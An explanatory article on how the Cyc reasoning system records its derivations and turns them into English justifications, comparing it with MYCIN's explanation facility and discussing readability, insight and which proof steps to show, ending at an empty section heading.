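# How Cyc explained its answers in English, and how readable the explanations were

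## What Cyc is and why it was made to explain itself

Cyc is a computer system that answers questions by logical reasoning over a very large collection of hand-written facts and rules, most of them about the everyday world. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began the project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Cycorp, a company that split off from MCC at the end of 1994, has developed it since. Cyc can also explain an answer in English by turning the steps of reasoning that led to it into sentences. In 2003 chemists graded explanations of this kind in a trial called Project Halo.

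Lenat was reacting to expert systems, the rule-based programs that were AI's main success in the 1970s. An expert system holds if-then rules from specialists in one field. It often does well inside that field but can fail absurdly outside it. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a history of Cyc by seven Cycorp employees, repeats two examples. A loan program approves an applicant who claims twenty years in the same job and gives his age as eighteen. A skin-disease program diagnoses measles when a user describes a rusty 1969 Chevrolet. Both programs applied their rules correctly, but they had no rules about how early people start work or whether cars can catch diseases.

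Lenat's team decided to write that sort of knowledge down. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues) describes the aim as a store of formal background knowledge that would support reasoning in many domains. Most of it is knowledge that writers leave out because every reader already has it. To understand that an assassin killed President Lincoln, a reader must know that a President has to be alive and that dead people stay dead. Textbooks don't state this, so a program could not learn it by reading, and without it a program would read badly anyway. The team therefore entered the knowledge by hand, and expected to need at least a million facts.

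### Assertions, microtheories and derivations

Cyc's knowledge base consists of assertions, each of which is one fact or one rule. Cycorp defines an assertion as a sentence in CycL, Cyc's formal language, together with a truth value and the context in which the sentence has that value. CycL extends predicate logic, the standard logic of "for all", "there exists", "and", "or" and "implies". Even a simple statement such as "dogs have four legs" is written `(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)`. Since three-legged dogs exist, this statement is only "default true", which means Cyc accepts it until something more specific overrides it. "All dogs are mammals" is "monotonically true" and allows no exceptions.

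In Cyc, a context is called a microtheory. Panton and colleagues show why contexts are needed with the example of a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire and, a moment later, that vampires don't exist. The first statement is true in fiction and the second is true in the real world. Cyc keeps such statements in separate microtheories, because assertions can conflict between microtheories but not within one. A microtheory also holds the assumptions its assertions share. For example, "Fluorine is a gas" is in a microtheory about normal physical conditions, so nobody has to repeat the temperature and pressure. An English sentence that leaves out the microtheory can therefore leave out a condition that must hold for the sentence to be true.

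Cyc's inference engine looks for assertions that together settle a question. For example, Panton and colleagues ask whether Lincoln was President two months after his assassination. To disprove this, the engine might start with the goal of showing that Lincoln was not President in June 1865. One rule is that a President must be alive, so it would be enough to show that Lincoln was not alive then. Another rule is that people who die stay dead, so it would be enough to show that he had died earlier. His death in April 1865 is a stored fact, so the search stops. This procedure is called backward chaining. The engine starts from the conclusion, finds a rule that would yield it, and treats the rule's conditions as new questions until only stored facts remain.

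Written out from the top, the result is a tree:

- Lincoln was not President in June 1865.
  - Rule: a President must be alive.
  - Lincoln was not alive in June 1865.
    - Rule: people who die stay dead.
    - Fact: Lincoln died in April 1865.

The whole tree is the derivation, or proof tree, and the items directly under a conclusion are its supports. The justification is the English text that a reader gets as the reason for the answer, although Cycorp's documents also use that word for the formal chain.

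Real derivations are much longer. According to Cycorp's *Technology Overview*, put online in April 2021, Cyc's chains of reasoning typically run to hundreds or even thousands of steps in an application. It also describes over 1,100 specialised inference engines that pass subproblems to one another, including one for balancing chemical equations. Cyc gathers arguments for and against a conclusion and weighs them. For example, all else being equal, a rule without exceptions beats a default rule. Since almost everything in the knowledge base is only true by default, a conclusion can be false even when every step is in order. Cycorp acknowledges this and gives it as a reason for showing users several answers with the arguments for and against each.

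The same document gives the company's own count of the knowledge base, which is more than 25 million general rules and assertions about roughly 1.5 million concepts. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a hostile source, gives a similar count of about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to produce. Nobody can know that many assertions, so a user, and quite often a builder, will first see a particular rule when an answer depends on it.

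Cycorp sells Cyc as reasoning software, mainly for health care, finance, energy and government work. The company seems to have stopped publishing research, judging by its *Publications* page, which in August 2026 listed nothing later than 2019. Lenat died in 2023. Liu concludes that Lenat's attempt to reach general intelligence by scaling up symbolic logic failed. Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, doesn't expect anyone to use Cyc off the shelf in place of a language model, but thinks the job Lenat took on still needs doing. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) agree that it needs doing in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*. Their group of 32 researchers includes two of the Cycorp employees who wrote the 2006 history.

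### What a justification was for

Cycorp lists generating English among the problems it had to solve before Cyc was usable, and says the purpose is to let users "audit, and therefore trust" the system. The claim about auditing is easier to defend than the claim about trust, because a user who reads the steps may spot one that is wrong for the case at hand. Cycorp adds that the user can then supply knowledge that overrides Cyc's in that context. If the loan program's approval had come with the line "the applicant has held the same job for twenty years", any clerk who could see the applicant's age would have caught the mistake.

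MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a medical application with higher stakes. Lucid, a new company marketing Cyc, was working with the Cleveland Clinic on software to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor would type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation on the sac around the heart), and the system was supposed to return the patients along with a clear chain of reasoning for selecting them. This would let the doctor check each step against the patient's record without redoing the search.

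Builders, by contrast, need explanations to find bad rules. A bad rule can go unnoticed among millions until it produces a wrong answer, and the derivation of that answer narrows the search to the rules it used. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the developers of MYCIN, describes how explanation in English grew out of debugging. MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infections. Edward Shortliffe, one of its developers, had added a command called RULE, which displayed the program's current rule in Lisp, a programming language. At their weekly meetings, the team realised that showing the same rule in English would help justify the program's questions to a physician.

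The third purpose is trust. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* cites a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. Explanations mattered to the physicians because they carry the moral and legal responsibility for acting on the advice. Trust is an awkward purpose, though, because the retrospective also lists persuasion among the reasons for wanting explanations, and persuading readers is different from helping them check the advice. Readers who are checking need to see the doubtful step, but a smooth text that glosses over it may well be more persuasive.

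### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN already used the basic scheme that Cyc would use, which was to record the reasoning and then translate the record into English. Randall Davis turned the RULE command into WHY and added a second command, HOW. Scott, Clancey and colleagues show both in a sample session in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN also reasoned by backward chaining, and asked the physician for facts it lacked. In the session, it asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule behind the question. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY shows the next goal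 up, which is to identify the organism. HOW shows the rules and facts that support a conclusion. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it gives the number and conclusions of another rule. When she asks how it established the gram stain, it replies that she told it so in answer to question 11. The English came from templates. MYCIN's rules were built from about 60 primitives, each with a phrase containing blanks to fill in, so a new rule made from the same primitives needed no new wording.

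### Readability and insight

The sentences in that session are stiff, but a physician could read them. MYCIN's developers became dissatisfied with its explanations mostly for reasons other than the prose.

Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, grant that the explanations accurately portray what MYCIN is doing. In their example, a rule checks whether the infection is meningitis before it checks whether the infection is bacterial, because the strategy is to settle the general disease before its subtypes. The physician who supplied the rule presumably knew this, but the rule contains only the order, so MYCIN could not explain the reason for it.

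Wallis and Shortliffe give a plainer example in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*. A user asks MYCIN whether it treats bloodstream infections of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with the antibiotic carbenicillin. MYCIN's answer is yes, and it lists carbenicillin together with one of three other drugs as the first choices. Two drugs work better in combination against serious infections of this kind, but the rule leaves that out because MYCIN could pick the right treatment without it. An expert would already know the reason, but a novice couldn't learn it from the explanation. Wallis and Shortliffe also complain that an answer usually covered only one rule, so users who wanted the overall reasoning had to call up every rule involved. MYCIN could merge several rules into one explanation if the user typed a number after WHY, but people seldom did this.

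The evidence MYCIN's builders had about its traces was a set of unsatisfactory answers, some of which they went through in a seminar in 1979 and 1980. These answers suggested that readers could follow each line of a trace and still not learn the reason. They did not show that most users were unable to follow the traces. William Clancey and William Swartout developed the problem into a general criticism of rule traces.

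A justification is readable if a reader can follow the text, which depends on its wording, its length and the order of its steps. It also gives insight if following it tells the reader why the answer came out as it did. That depends on what the rules contain and what the reader already knows.

The *Pseudomonas* answer is readable but gives no insight. Statements in CycL can have the opposite problem. For example, Cycorp's overview includes the principle that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream, which in CycL is `(causes FluidFlow-Translation Pipe-GenericConduit (DecreaseOnSlotFn diameterOfObject) conveyor-stationary (IncreaseOnSlotFn fluidPressure) objectMoving upstreamFrom)`. Cyc has used this principle to reason about oil pipelines, traffic and blood vessels. Someone puzzled by a blocked artery would want to know it, but few doctors could read it in this form. Better English would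 fix that, but it wouldn't help with the *Pseudomonas* rule, because the reason for that rule isn't anywhere in the program.

Cyc started with an advantage here because its builders had spent decades writing down the kind of background that MYCIN's rules leave out. In the Lincoln derivation, the rules are themselves the reasons for the answer. But Cyc can explain a rule this way only if someone has entered the reason for it. If an engineer entered "treat *Pseudomonas* with two drugs" without the reason for it, as MYCIN's builders did, Cyc's explanation would help a novice no more than MYCIN's did.

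## The record Cyc keeps of how it reached an answer

Cyc can explain a step only if it has recorded that step. Part of the record is in the knowledge base, where each assertion is stored with the reasons for accepting it. Cyc builds the rest in memory while it works on a question.

### Asserted arguments and deductions

According to Cycorp's *Glossary*, two types of argument can justify an assertion. An asserted argument records which user or application stated the assertion, and when. A deduction records that Cyc inferred the assertion from others.

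If an engineer enters "sodium hydroxide is a strong base", the asserted argument will record her name and the date, but not why she believed it. A reader who keeps asking for reasons will get no further unless someone has also linked the assertion to an outside source such as a textbook.

Cycorp's *Deduction*, a page of the same glossary, defines a deduction as a list of all the premises that entail a new assertion, one of which is a rule. Cyc creates a deduction when forward inference succeeds. In forward inference, the counterpart of backward chaining, a rule fires as soon as its conditions become true, without anyone asking a question. For example, when someone adds the fact that a sample is a sodium hydroxide solution, Cyc might conclude at once that the sample is corrosive. It would store this conclusion as a new assertion, together with a deduction that lists the added fact and the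 rule that sodium hydroxide solutions are corrosive.

A stored deduction records only one step of reasoning. Cycorp's *MELD features* (1998), a manual for a version of Cyc's formal language, describes the support for an inferred assertion as an outline of the final step. To recover a longer chain, Cyc has to look up the arguments for each premise, then for the premises behind those arguments, and so on until it reaches assertions that somebody entered.

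One assertion can have several arguments, of either type or both. Two sets of premises may lead to the same conclusion, or an engineer may enter something that Cyc had already inferred. Cyc needs these records for maintenance as well as for explanation. When someone deletes a premise, Cyc has to find the conclusions that depended on it and withdraw those that have no other argument.

This makes it less clear what counts as a faithful explanation. When Cyc uses a stored assertion to answer a question, it needs only the assertion to be true. The assertion might have three arguments behind it, one of which could be that an engineer typed it in years ago. No single one of them produced the answer, so an explanation could correctly give any of the three.

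### What Cyc keeps from a query

While it answers a question, Cyc keeps in memory an explicit record of the facts, rules and calculations used in successful proofs. It later composes an explanation from this derivation.

Cyc adds items to the derivation through two operations, which Cycorp calls transformation and removal. A transformation is a step of backward chaining, in which Cyc uses a rule to replace one question with others. In a removal, Cyc settles part of the problem directly, from a stored fact or by running code. Transformations therefore add rules to the tree, and removals add facts and calculations at its ends. One conclusion can also support another. Panton and colleagues print part of a tree for the question "Can the Earth run a marathon?", in which the proof that it can't rests on a more general proof that inanimate objects can't.

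The derivation leaves out the search. *Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues, 2007) describes this search. At most points in a query, Cyc has several logically correct moves available, such as splitting a compound question into parts or looking up whether a statement is true. A component called the Tactician scores the moves and tries the most promising first. The engine also abandons whole branches that it predicts will be unproductive. A few moves almost always fail, but Cyc tries them anyway because they take little time.

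Taylor and colleagues trained small neural networks to order the moves instead. After fourteen rounds of training on 382 queries, the best networks scored better than Cyc's hand-tuned Tactician on 381 other queries. The score counted the moves used and added a heavy penalty for each query missed. Changing the order of the moves can greatly affect how long Cyc takes to find a proof, but the finished proof can be identical. A reader couldn't tell from the proof alone how many moves Cyc had used to find it.

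This omission hardly matters to most readers. A published mathematical proof also leaves out the author's wrong turns, and someone who wants to know why the result is true doesn't miss them. The omission matters more when Cyc finds no answer. Taylor and colleagues call Cyc's inference sound but not always complete, because users normally limit time or memory (150 seconds per query in their experiment). "No answer" can therefore mean that no proof exists, or that Cyc stopped before it found one. Neither case produces a derivation, so an explanation built from successful proofs can't show which one occurred.

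Cyc can preserve the history of a search in a separate data structure. Cycorp's *Inference* describes this structure as organising all the information the engine uses and all the decisions it makes during a query. If the user ran the query in "browsable mode", an expert can examine the structure afterwards with a debugging tool described in Cycorp's *Inference browser*. The tool displays the rules and facts used, the microtheories that were visible and the time each step took, even for a query that failed. Cycorp warns that understanding everything it displays takes a great deal of practice. A doctor or a chemist would get little from it.

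### A worked example

The derivation below is an illustration, not Cyc output. The question asks for the concentration of hydroxide ions in 500 mL of a solution that contains 0.5 mol of sodium hydroxide. An electrolyte is a substance that dissociates, or splits into ions, when it dissolves. "Molar" means moles per litre. The eight numbered lines are the supports at the ends of the branches, and the unnumbered lines are conclusions. A star marks each support that states a fact or rule of chemistry.

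- The sample's hydroxide concentration is 1.0 molar.
  - The sample is a strong electrolyte.
    - (1) The sample is a sodium hydroxide solution.
    - Sodium hydroxide is a strong electrolyte.
      - (2) Sodium hydroxide is a strong base. ★
      - (3) Strong bases are strong electrolytes. ★
    - (4) A solution takes its solute's electrolyte status.
  - (5) Strong electrolytes dissociate completely. ★
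  - The sample's sodium hydroxide concentration is 1.0 molar.
    - (6) The sample holds 0.5 mol in 500 mL.
    - (7) 500 mL is 0.5 L.
    - (8) 0.5 divided by 0.5 is 1.0.

Even this is simplified, since a complete derivation would also need the definition of molarity and the fact that each unit of sodium hydroxide releases one hydroxide ion.

Supports 1 and 6 repeat the question, and 7 and 8 are arithmetic. Support 4 looks odd because a chemist wouldn't write it down. Cyc would need something like it because a solution and the substance dissolved in it are different things, and in formal logic a fact about one doesn't carry over to the other unless a rule allows it. A chemistry student who got this question wrong would probably need one of the starred lines. The stars are added for the reader, though. Logically, the answer depends equally on all eight supports, and deciding which to show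 is a separate task.

### Results that come from code

Most of these supports are assertions, which Cyc can at least try to turn into English sentences. But Cyc does the division in support 8 by running a program, and Cycorp calls this kind of support an HL support. HL stands for "heuristic level", the form in which Cyc stores knowledge and reasons with it, as opposed to the form it uses to communicate with people.

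Cycorp's *HL support* describes these supports as a way of packaging justifications that are "either impractical or impossible to manifest". One support can stand for thousands or even millions of justifications. Some supports are guaranteed to reduce to stored assertions, while others represent reasoning that exists only as code.

Cyc has special modules for following chains of categories, because statements of the form "every A is a B" are so common. One of these modules might handle the step from sodium hydroxide to strong electrolytes. The tree would then contain a single support, "sodium hydroxide is a strong electrolyte", in place of statements 2 and 3. This would be correct, but the tree would no longer show the reader two of the three chemistry statements. Cyc could still recover them, because they are stored assertions.

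The division leaves nothing like that to recover, which is harmless because anyone can redo the calculation. The gap matters more when the code does something harder, such as balancing chemical equations, for which Cyc has a specialised engine. If the balancing happens entirely in code, a reader can still check the result by counting the atoms on each side, but no list of assertions will show how the engine arrived at it.

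Facts from outside databases raise a smaller problem. Panton and colleagues explain that Cyc leaves data such as stock prices in the original database, looks them up when it needs them to answer a question, and reasons with them as it does with its own facts. Cyc can report the price it used and its source, but the price may have changed by the time a reader checks it, so a faithful explanation may no longer match the database.

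### Default rules and arguments against

Many conclusions in Cyc also depend on Cyc having no proof of something. The standard example in Cycorp's manual is the rule that birds can fly, which has a stated exception for penguins. If Cyc concludes that a particular bird can fly, the supports are the rule and the fact that it is a bird, but the conclusion also depends on Cyc having no proof that the bird is a penguin. Nobody entered this lack of proof as an assertion, and it has no obvious place in Cycorp's definition of a deduction as a list of premises that entail the conclusion.

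In the 1998 manual, rules are true only by default unless someone specifies otherwise. The main exception is simple facts about categories, which count as always true. By that standard, supports 2 and 3 in the sodium hydroxide example could be always true, but support 5 would be a default rule. The answer of 1.0 molar would then depend on the eight supports and on Cyc having found no exception to the fifth. How strongly that search result supports the answer depends on what exceptions engineers have entered and how long Cyc looked. Cyc could have missed an exception, and an English explanation that simply states the rule leaves out that possibility.

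Sometimes Cyc does find an argument against its conclusion. Suppose we added to the question that the bottle had stood open for a month. Sodium hydroxide reacts with carbon dioxide from the air, which uses up hydroxide. Cyc now has an argument that the concentration is below 1.0 molar, and has to compare it with the original argument.

According to the manual, Cyc accepts an assertion if there is at least one argument for it and, for every argument against it, Cyc prefers some argument in favour. Engineers can state directly that one assertion overrides another, or write rules from which Cyc infers which argument to prefer. If two exceptionless facts in the same microtheory contradict each other, weighing them can't resolve the contradiction, and the system should report an error.

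If Cyc accepts the argument for 1.0 molar, its derivation looks exactly like the tree above. The argument about the open bottle isn't in that tree, because it didn't contribute to the conclusion. This seems a serious omission, since anyone checking the answer would want to know about the open bottle more than about the conversion from millilitres to litres. To explain why Cyc accepted the answer, the text would need to include the omitted argument and the reason Cyc chose the other one. Cyc can at least alert users when it can construct arguments both for and against a conclusion, according to *Cyc Architecture and API*, a description of the system's components.

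### Conjectures

When deduction finds no answer, Cyc can turn to abduction, which fills the gap in an argument with a plausible conjecture and produces a provisional answer. Cycorp limits abduction to backward inference, which Cyc uses when answering a question. In some applications the conjectures are the main product. Cycorp says some of its most dramatic applications are those in which Cyc generates plausible "what if" scenarios about the future.

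Suppose the chemistry question doesn't name the dissolved substance, and we know only that the sample came from a cleaning product and turns red litmus paper blue, which is a sign of a base. Deduction can't establish support 1 from these facts. Abduction might supply it as a conjecture, because sodium hydroxide is a common ingredient of drain cleaners and would explain the litmus result.

The tree would then have the same shape and the same eight lines. All three chemistry statements and the arithmetic would still be true. But ammonia is also common in cleaning products and turns litmus blue. It is a weak base, so most of it doesn't form ions in water. If the sample contained ammonia, 1.0 molar would be far too high.

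Cyc keeps track of which supports it conjectured by abduction, and users can confirm or reject them when they read the explanation. The record has to mark these conjectures because an English sentence such as "the sample is a sodium hydroxide solution" reads the same whether somebody measured it or Cyc conjectured it.

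## Turning formal statements into English sentences

Cyc has to put each support, whether a fact, a rule or a conjecture, into English before most users can read it. It generates the wording automatically, using a lexicon that links concepts to words. Each relation also has a sentence pattern with slots for the things it relates. Cyc fills each slot by running the same procedure on the slot's contents, so it can build long sentences out of small pieces.

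### Words for concepts

Names such as `Tree-ThePlant` are only labels for the engineers, even though they look like English. To print the word "tree", Cyc needs assertions about the word itself. Panton and colleagues show two of them: one links the word, as a count noun, to the concept of a tree, and the other gives its singular form as "tree".

Cyc needs to know which nouns are count nouns because English allows "a tree" but not "a furniture". *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, jokingly gives `(isa Witbrock LawnFurniture)` as a statement that Cyc should reject, and translates it as "Michael Witbrock is a piece of lawn furniture". A program that only put "is a" between the two names would leave out "piece of".

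Verbs need more information. For example, the lexicon has separate entries for "eat" with an object ("termites eat wood") and without one ("termites eat"). Cyc uses the same lexicon to read and write English. In 2006 the lexicon covered over 20,000 single-word forms, 40,000 phrases and more than 100,000 proper names. It needs phrases because many concepts have no single-word name. In Cycorp's glossary, for instance, `Guitar-Electric` corresponds to "electric guitar".

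Looking up a word is the simplest kind of generation. A user named neophyte asked on the programming forum Stack Overflow how to get the English for a Cyc concept (*natural language word phrase for cyc term*). A reply gives the command `(generate-phrase #$Dog)`, which returns "dog" in OpenCyc, a free version of Cyc.

### A simple fact

The relation `hasDiet` links a kind of animal to what it eats. Panton and colleagues print its whole sentence pattern, along with a sentence that Cyc generated from it:

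- Input: `(hasDiet Termite Wood)`
- Output: "Termites typically eat wood."

The pattern joins four phrases in a fixed order:

| Part of the pattern | What it produces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `(BestDetNbarFn-Indefinite (TermParaphraseFn :ARG1))` | The first item, as an indefinite noun phrase | termites |
| `(BestNLWordFormOfLexemeFn-Constrained Adverb TypicalTheWord)` | The adverb of "typical" | typically |
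| `(BestHeadVerbForInitialSubjectFn Eat-TheWord)` | "Eat", in the form that fits the subject | eat |
| `(BestDetNbarFn-Indefinite (TermParaphraseFn :ARG2))` | The second item, as an indefinite noun phrase | wood |

These instructions produce most of the grammar. The same instruction makes "termites" plural and keeps "wood" singular, presumably because "wood" is a mass noun here, and the verb then agrees with "termites". If the pattern were just the text "___ typically eats ___", Cyc would print "Termite typically eats wood".

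The word "typically" also comes from the pattern. It suits a default rule, since a few termites may eat something else. But this pattern doesn't check whether an assertion is a default, so Cyc would also print "typically" for a diet without exceptions. If a relation's pattern has no such adverb, its default assertions may read like universal truths.

`TermParaphraseFn` makes the procedure recursive. It stands for the English version of whatever is in the slot, whether that is a single concept or a longer expression. Cycorp's glossary gives an example of one sentence inside another: `(beliefs GeorgeWashington (likesAsFriend ThomasJefferson JohnAdams))`. Cyc would start with the inner sentence, perhaps as "Thomas Jefferson considers John Adams a friend", and then put the result into the pattern for `beliefs`, giving "George Washington believes that Thomas Jefferson considers John Adams a friend".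 These English sentences were made up for illustration, but they show why nobody has to write a separate pattern for beliefs about friendship.

### A rule with variables

Rules combine such statements with variables and logical words. The example below, including its relation `soluteOf` and its English, is constructed. It is a version of support 4 in the sodium hydroxide derivation, limited to strong electrolytes:

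```
(implies
  (thereExists ?SUBSTANCE
    (and
      (soluteOf ?SUBSTANCE ?SOLUTION)
      (genls ?SUBSTANCE StrongElectrolyte)))
  (isa ?SOLUTION StrongElectrolyte))
```

A question mark introduces a variable. `genls` is Cyc's relation for "is a kind of", and `isa` is its relation for "is an instance of". The generator can work from the innermost statements outwards:

| Piece of the rule | English so far |
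|---|---|
| `soluteOf` | SUBSTANCE is the solute of SOLUTION |
| `genls` | SUBSTANCE is a type of strong electrolyte |
| `and` | SUBSTANCE is the solute of SOLUTION and SUBSTANCE is a type of strong electrolyte |
| `thereExists` | there exists some SUBSTANCE such that SUBSTANCE is the solute of SOLUTION and SUBSTANCE is a type of strong electrolyte |
| `isa` | SOLUTION is an instance of strong electrolyte |

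Finally, `implies` puts "if" before the condition and "then" before the conclusion:

> If there exists some SUBSTANCE such that SUBSTANCE is the solute of SOLUTION and SUBSTANCE is a type of strong electrolyte, then SOLUTION is an instance of strong electrolyte.

A chemist would write "A solution of a strong electrolyte is itself a strong electrolyte." The generated sentence means the same thing and every part of it is grammatical, but most people would have to read it twice.

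### Why Cycorp generates English this way

The great advantage of this method is that one predicate's sentence patterns serve every assertion that uses the predicate. In mid-2004, according to Witbrock and colleagues, Cyc had more than 2.2 million assertions but fewer than 15,000 predicates (the relations and properties that need sentence patterns), an average of about 150 assertions per predicate. When an engineer writes a new rule using existing relations and concepts, Cyc, like MYCIN, can put it into English at once, without the hand-written explanation templates that rival systems in the Halo trial used. It can also explain minor details, such as the conversion of millilitres to litres.

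This works only if the patterns and words exist, so whoever adds a relation also has to supply a pattern for it. Panton and colleagues describe interface tools that help with this. A bad pattern spoils every sentence that uses the relation until someone corrects the pattern.

Generated English can also help people check the knowledge they enter. Witbrock and colleagues describe a form in which users type facts in English and Cyc, where appropriate, rephrases them. If Cyc has misread an entry, the user may notice the mistake in the rephrased version. For this purpose, a stiff sentence that closely follows the stored statement is more useful than an elegant one that hides a difference between what the user meant and what Cyc stored.

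### Where the clumsiness comes from

This coverage comes with clumsy English. Panton and colleagues say that Cyc can generate either terse text that may be ambiguous or more precise text that may be wordy and stilted. The assertion `(agentTypeSellsProductType Cafe-Org Coffee-Hot)` shows why it is hard to be both terse and precise. Witbrock and colleagues translate it as "Cafés sell coffee." A more literal version, constructed here, would be "Organisations of the type café sell products of the type hot coffee." The literal version sounds unnatural, but the short one leaves unclear whether cafés sell hot drinks or bags of beans.

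Much of the stiffness comes from printing the logic word for word. Cycorp's glossary has a rule that applies to every `?LEAF`: if it is a leaf, its colour is green. The glossary explains this in English as "every leaf is green". To produce that sentence, a generator has to detect that the condition only gives the variable's type, then replace both the variable and the condition with "every leaf". The solution rule is harder because its condition relates two variables. A program could still turn it into the chemist's sentence, but it would need a method for expressing one variable as the phrase "of a strong electrolyte".

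Cyc may also lose the form in which the engineer wrote the rule. According to the glossary, Cyc converts each statement into a standard form for storage, and two different but logically equivalent statements can end up the same. Another module converts the stored form back into a logically equivalent statement, which may not be the one the engineer typed. Equivalent statements don't always sound equally natural in English. "Every cloud is white or grey" is equivalent to "Everything is white, or grey, or not a cloud", but only the first sounds natural.

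Variables are awkward to translate because English has no ordinary names for them. Printing SUBSTANCE and SOLUTION makes a sentence look like computer code, and the names may be poor because engineers can choose them arbitrarily. Replacing the names with descriptions of the variables' types can produce ungrammatical English. Pease (2007), in *need better default NL paraphrase for predicate variable*, reports an example from the English generator for SUMO, a different formal ontology. The generator's paraphrase of a rule about reflexive relations, which hold between a thing and itself, includes the phrases "for all an entity" and "the binary relation the entity the entity".

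The second phrase has no verb because the relation is a variable, so no particular relation's pattern can supply one. Pease suggests "a binary relation holds between the entity and the entity". This is better, but it still leaves out the point of the rule, which is that both entities are the same thing. A person would show this by writing "itself" in place of the second "the entity".

When an engineer asserts that something exists without identifying it, Cyc automatically creates a function, known as a Skolem function, to stand for it. For example, Cyc might need a term for "the solute that this solution must have". Engineers have no reason to write a good English phrase for each of these functions, so a sentence that mentions one is likely to be awkward.

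Other odd phrases come from distinctions that Cyc needs for reasoning but people rarely mention. Here is a rule from the glossary:

```
(implies
  (isa ?BIRD FlightlessBird)
  (behaviorIncapable ?BIRD Flying-FlappingWings doneBy))
```

A literal version, also a constructed example, is "If BIRD is a flightless bird, then BIRD is incapable of being the doer of flying by flapping wings." It sounds silly, but it rules out only flight that the bird performs by flapping its wings. "Flightless birds can't fly" is slightly too strong, because a penguin can fly in an aeroplane.

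Cyc represents events in similar detail. Panton and colleagues show how it translates "Bill Clinton sleeps" into a CycL statement that there exists a sleeping whose "bodily doer" is Bill Clinton. If Cyc translated this back piece by piece, the three-word sentence would become a longer one about the bodily doer of a sleeping.

Witbrock and colleagues saw the effect of such distinctions when reviewers evaluated 900 sentences that Cyc had suggested as possible facts. They traced most unclear sentences to either faulty generation or the use of a relation meant for a structural or internal concept that people don't naturally talk about. A better sentence pattern can fix faulty generation. It may not help much with the second problem, because readers would need an explanation of the concept before any wording made sense to them.

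### The sodium hydroxide example in generated style

The sentences below express the eight supports from the sodium hydroxide derivation as a generator of this kind might write them. They are invented examples, not Cyc output.

1. Sodium hydroxide is the solute of the sample.
2. Sodium hydroxide is a type of strong base.
3. Strong base is a type of strong electrolyte.
4. If there exists some SUBSTANCE such that SUBSTANCE is the solute of SOLUTION and SUBSTANCE is a type of strong electrolyte, then SOLUTION is an instance of strong electrolyte.
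5. If SOLUTION is an instance of strong electrolyte and SUBSTANCE is the solute of SOLUTION, then the degree of dissociation of SUBSTANCE in SOLUTION is 100 percent.
6. The amount of sodium hydroxide in the sample is 0.5 moles and the volume of the sample is 500 millilitres.
7. 500 millilitres is equal to 0.5 litres.
8. 0.5 divided by 0.5 is equal to 1.0.

The simple facts are fairly readable, but the two rules are hard to follow. A reader also has to work out that SOLUTION stands for the sample and SUBSTANCE for sodium hydroxide. Cyc found these matches when it applied the rules, so it could replace the placeholders with the specific terms. Sentence 4 would then read "If sodium hydroxide is the solute of the sample and sodium hydroxide is a type of strong electrolyte, then the sample is an instance of strong electrolyte."

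Readers seem to want concrete examples. Witbrock and colleagues asked people to review rules proposed by a machine-learning program, and found that the rules were hard to understand in the abstract. Whenever reviewers could ask for an example, they did. They reviewed about twenty rules an hour, while reviewers of suggested facts got through about four a minute if they could skip any they were unsure about. Judging whether a rule is correct takes longer than reading it, so difficulty understanding the rules can explain only part of that gap.

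But substitution makes the text more repetitive. The new sentence 4 repeats all of sentence 1, since Cyc composes each sentence independently. "Sodium hydroxide" already appears three times in the list, where a person would soon switch to "it". To use "it" correctly, a program has to track what the previous sentence was about and check that "it" couldn't refer to the sample instead.

### From sentences to a paragraph

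Suppose an engineer fixed all of this, so that each of the eight sentences was as good as a chemist's. The list would still be a poor explanation. A chemist might write:

> Sodium hydroxide is a strong base, so it dissociates completely in water. Half a mole in half a litre therefore gives a hydroxide concentration of 1.0 molar.

The chemist leaves out the category "strong electrolyte" and the rule about solutions, and converts the volume without comment. The words "so" and "therefore" show which statements support which. Cyc's derivation contains those links, but they are lost when Cyc generates each support as a separate sentence. Witbrock and colleagues say that Cyc could generate English "in the context of a proof" as well as in isolation, and a generator with access to the proof can at least add words like "so" and "therefore".

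Ordering the sentences is a separate problem. The derivation is a tree, with one branch about dissociation and another about the amount of sodium hydroxide, and its logic doesn't determine which branch should come first. Listing the supports in tree order here starts the text with a fact already stated in the question.

The list also lacks emphasis. "500 millilitres is equal to 0.5 litres" gets its own sentence, just as complete dissociation does. The sentence patterns can't mark one as the key idea and the other as routine, because each pattern applies to a relation wherever it occurs. The same unit conversion might be the whole point of an explanation for a child learning about litres.

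What the paragraph should include therefore depends on the reader, but the CycL statements about sodium hydroxide contain no information about the reader. A chemist might need only the first clause of the two-sentence version, while a beginner might need all of it and a definition of "molar", which isn't among the eight supports.

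## Choosing which steps to show

The eight generated sentences about sodium hydroxide total 115 words, while the chemist's paragraph has 27. The difference matters little for such a small question, but at about 14 words per support, a derivation with 500 supports would take about 7,000 words, or half an hour to read. Real derivations can be even longer, and some of Cyc's justifications in the Halo trial filled more than 16 pages.

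The explanations are long partly because they repeat proofs. Cyc might prove a conclusion once and use it in several places, but a program that prints the derivation as a tree will print the proof each time. Suppose the question also asked for the concentration of sodium ions and the total concentration of ions. All three answers depend on sodium hydroxide being a strong electrolyte, so the proof of that would appear three times. Printing it once and referring back to it shortens the explanation without losing anything, whereas any other cut leaves out something the answer depends on.

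### Filtering by type of step

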